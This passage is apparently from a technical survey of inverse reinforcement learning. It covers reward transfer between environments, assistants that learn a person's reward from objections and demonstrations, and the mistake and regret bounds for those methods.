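The best version skipped the phase that the proof requires, so the guarantee does not cover it. In a second test with 100 mazes, that version did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. If such a maze is open, the agent moves at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same to it.

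In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) consider errors that arise after the observer has chosen one reward. The usual method estimates the reward in the old environment, then treats the estimate as exact when planning for the new one. Hao and colleagues solve the estimation and planning problems together. They proved that this removes the direct effect of errors from an imperfect fit in the first stage, but not that of errors in the estimated transition probabilities.

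They tested the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. With 2,500 expert episodes, solving the two problems together reduced the mean squared error in the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7. Treatment decisions improved only slightly, with regret falling from 0.171 to 0.168. The proven upper bound on regret also falls slowly, since halving it takes about 16 times as much data from both environments.

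The method can't identify which reward the observer should transfer. In their experiment, Hao and colleagues resolve that ambiguity beforehand by assuming a fixed reward for giving no treatment. If that assumption is wrong, more data will not correct it.

### Learning from corrections

So far, the observer has had to act without learning whether its choice was right. Amin and colleagues consider an assistant that acts for a person in a series of tasks, proposing a policy in each. If the policy is worse than the person's best policy by more than a tolerance ε, the person objects and demonstrates what to do. The aim is to limit the number of objections, whatever tasks come up.

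The assistant may never learn the person's reward. If every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, even if many rewards still fit what it has seen. A varied series of tasks may cause more mistakes, but the assistant learns something about the reward from each one.

The algorithm represents the unknown reward θ as a point with d coordinates, each between −1 and 1. It keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains every value of θ that is still possible.

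1. The assistant proposes the policy that would be best if θ were at the centre of the ellipsoid.
2. If the person objects, the demonstrated policy is better than the proposal under the true θ but not under the centre. The known task reward cancels when the assistant compares these two facts, which leaves a linear condition on θ.
3. This condition cuts the ellipsoid through its centre. The assistant discards the half that can't contain θ and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the rest.

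Each mistake reduces the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2d+2)). The cuts never remove points within ε/2 of the true θ in every coordinate, so the volume can't shrink forever. Comparing the first and last volumes gives at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

mistakes, which is O(d² log(d/ε)). For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065.

Amin and colleagues also proved that every algorithm makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. In the proof, an adversary repeatedly asks whether one coordinate of θ is above or below the middle of its remaining range. The assistant is wrong about half the time, and each answer halves only that coordinate's range. If the assistant could choose the tasks itself, it could halve every range at once, as in Amin and Singh's binary search, and would need only O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations.

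The limit is higher when the person demonstrates single trajectories instead of whole policies, because the assistant has to combine many trajectories before each cut. The person also has to start from the state where the assistant went wrong, since a demonstration from the beginning might never reach that state.

Later work measures the total loss instead of counting mistakes, and lets the assistant see the person's choice after every task. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) gives an efficient method whose total loss grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks. In February, *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) still listed a practical limit that does not grow with the number of tasks as an open problem. By September, *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) had solved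 it, showing that when the rewards and options are d-dimensional vectors of length at most 1, the best achievable expected total loss is of order √d for any number of tasks.

A finite list allows a much simpler bound. Suppose the assistant always follows the best policy for some remaining candidate. If the person objects, that candidate must be false, because the policy has no regret under that candidate. Each mistake removes at least one false candidate, so there can be at most L − 1 mistakes, the same bound as when the observer eliminates candidates one environment at a time.

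The assistant can do better by proposing the policy that is optimal for the most remaining candidates. After an objection, the only candidates left are those for which the demonstrated policy is optimal and the rejected one is not. They can't outnumber the candidates for which the reverse is true, or the assistant would have proposed the demonstrated policy. Each objection removes that second group, so at most half of the remaining candidates survive it. The assistant therefore makes at most log₂ L mistakes, or five for a list of 36. Both bounds require the true candidate to be on the list and the person never to object by mistake.

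An assistant can make far fewer mistakes than the number of tests needed to identify the true candidate. In the earlier example with 36 rooms, finding the favourite could take 35 tests with two open rooms each. An assistant that picks a room for the person in each test makes at most one mistake, because the person objects only if the other room is the favourite.
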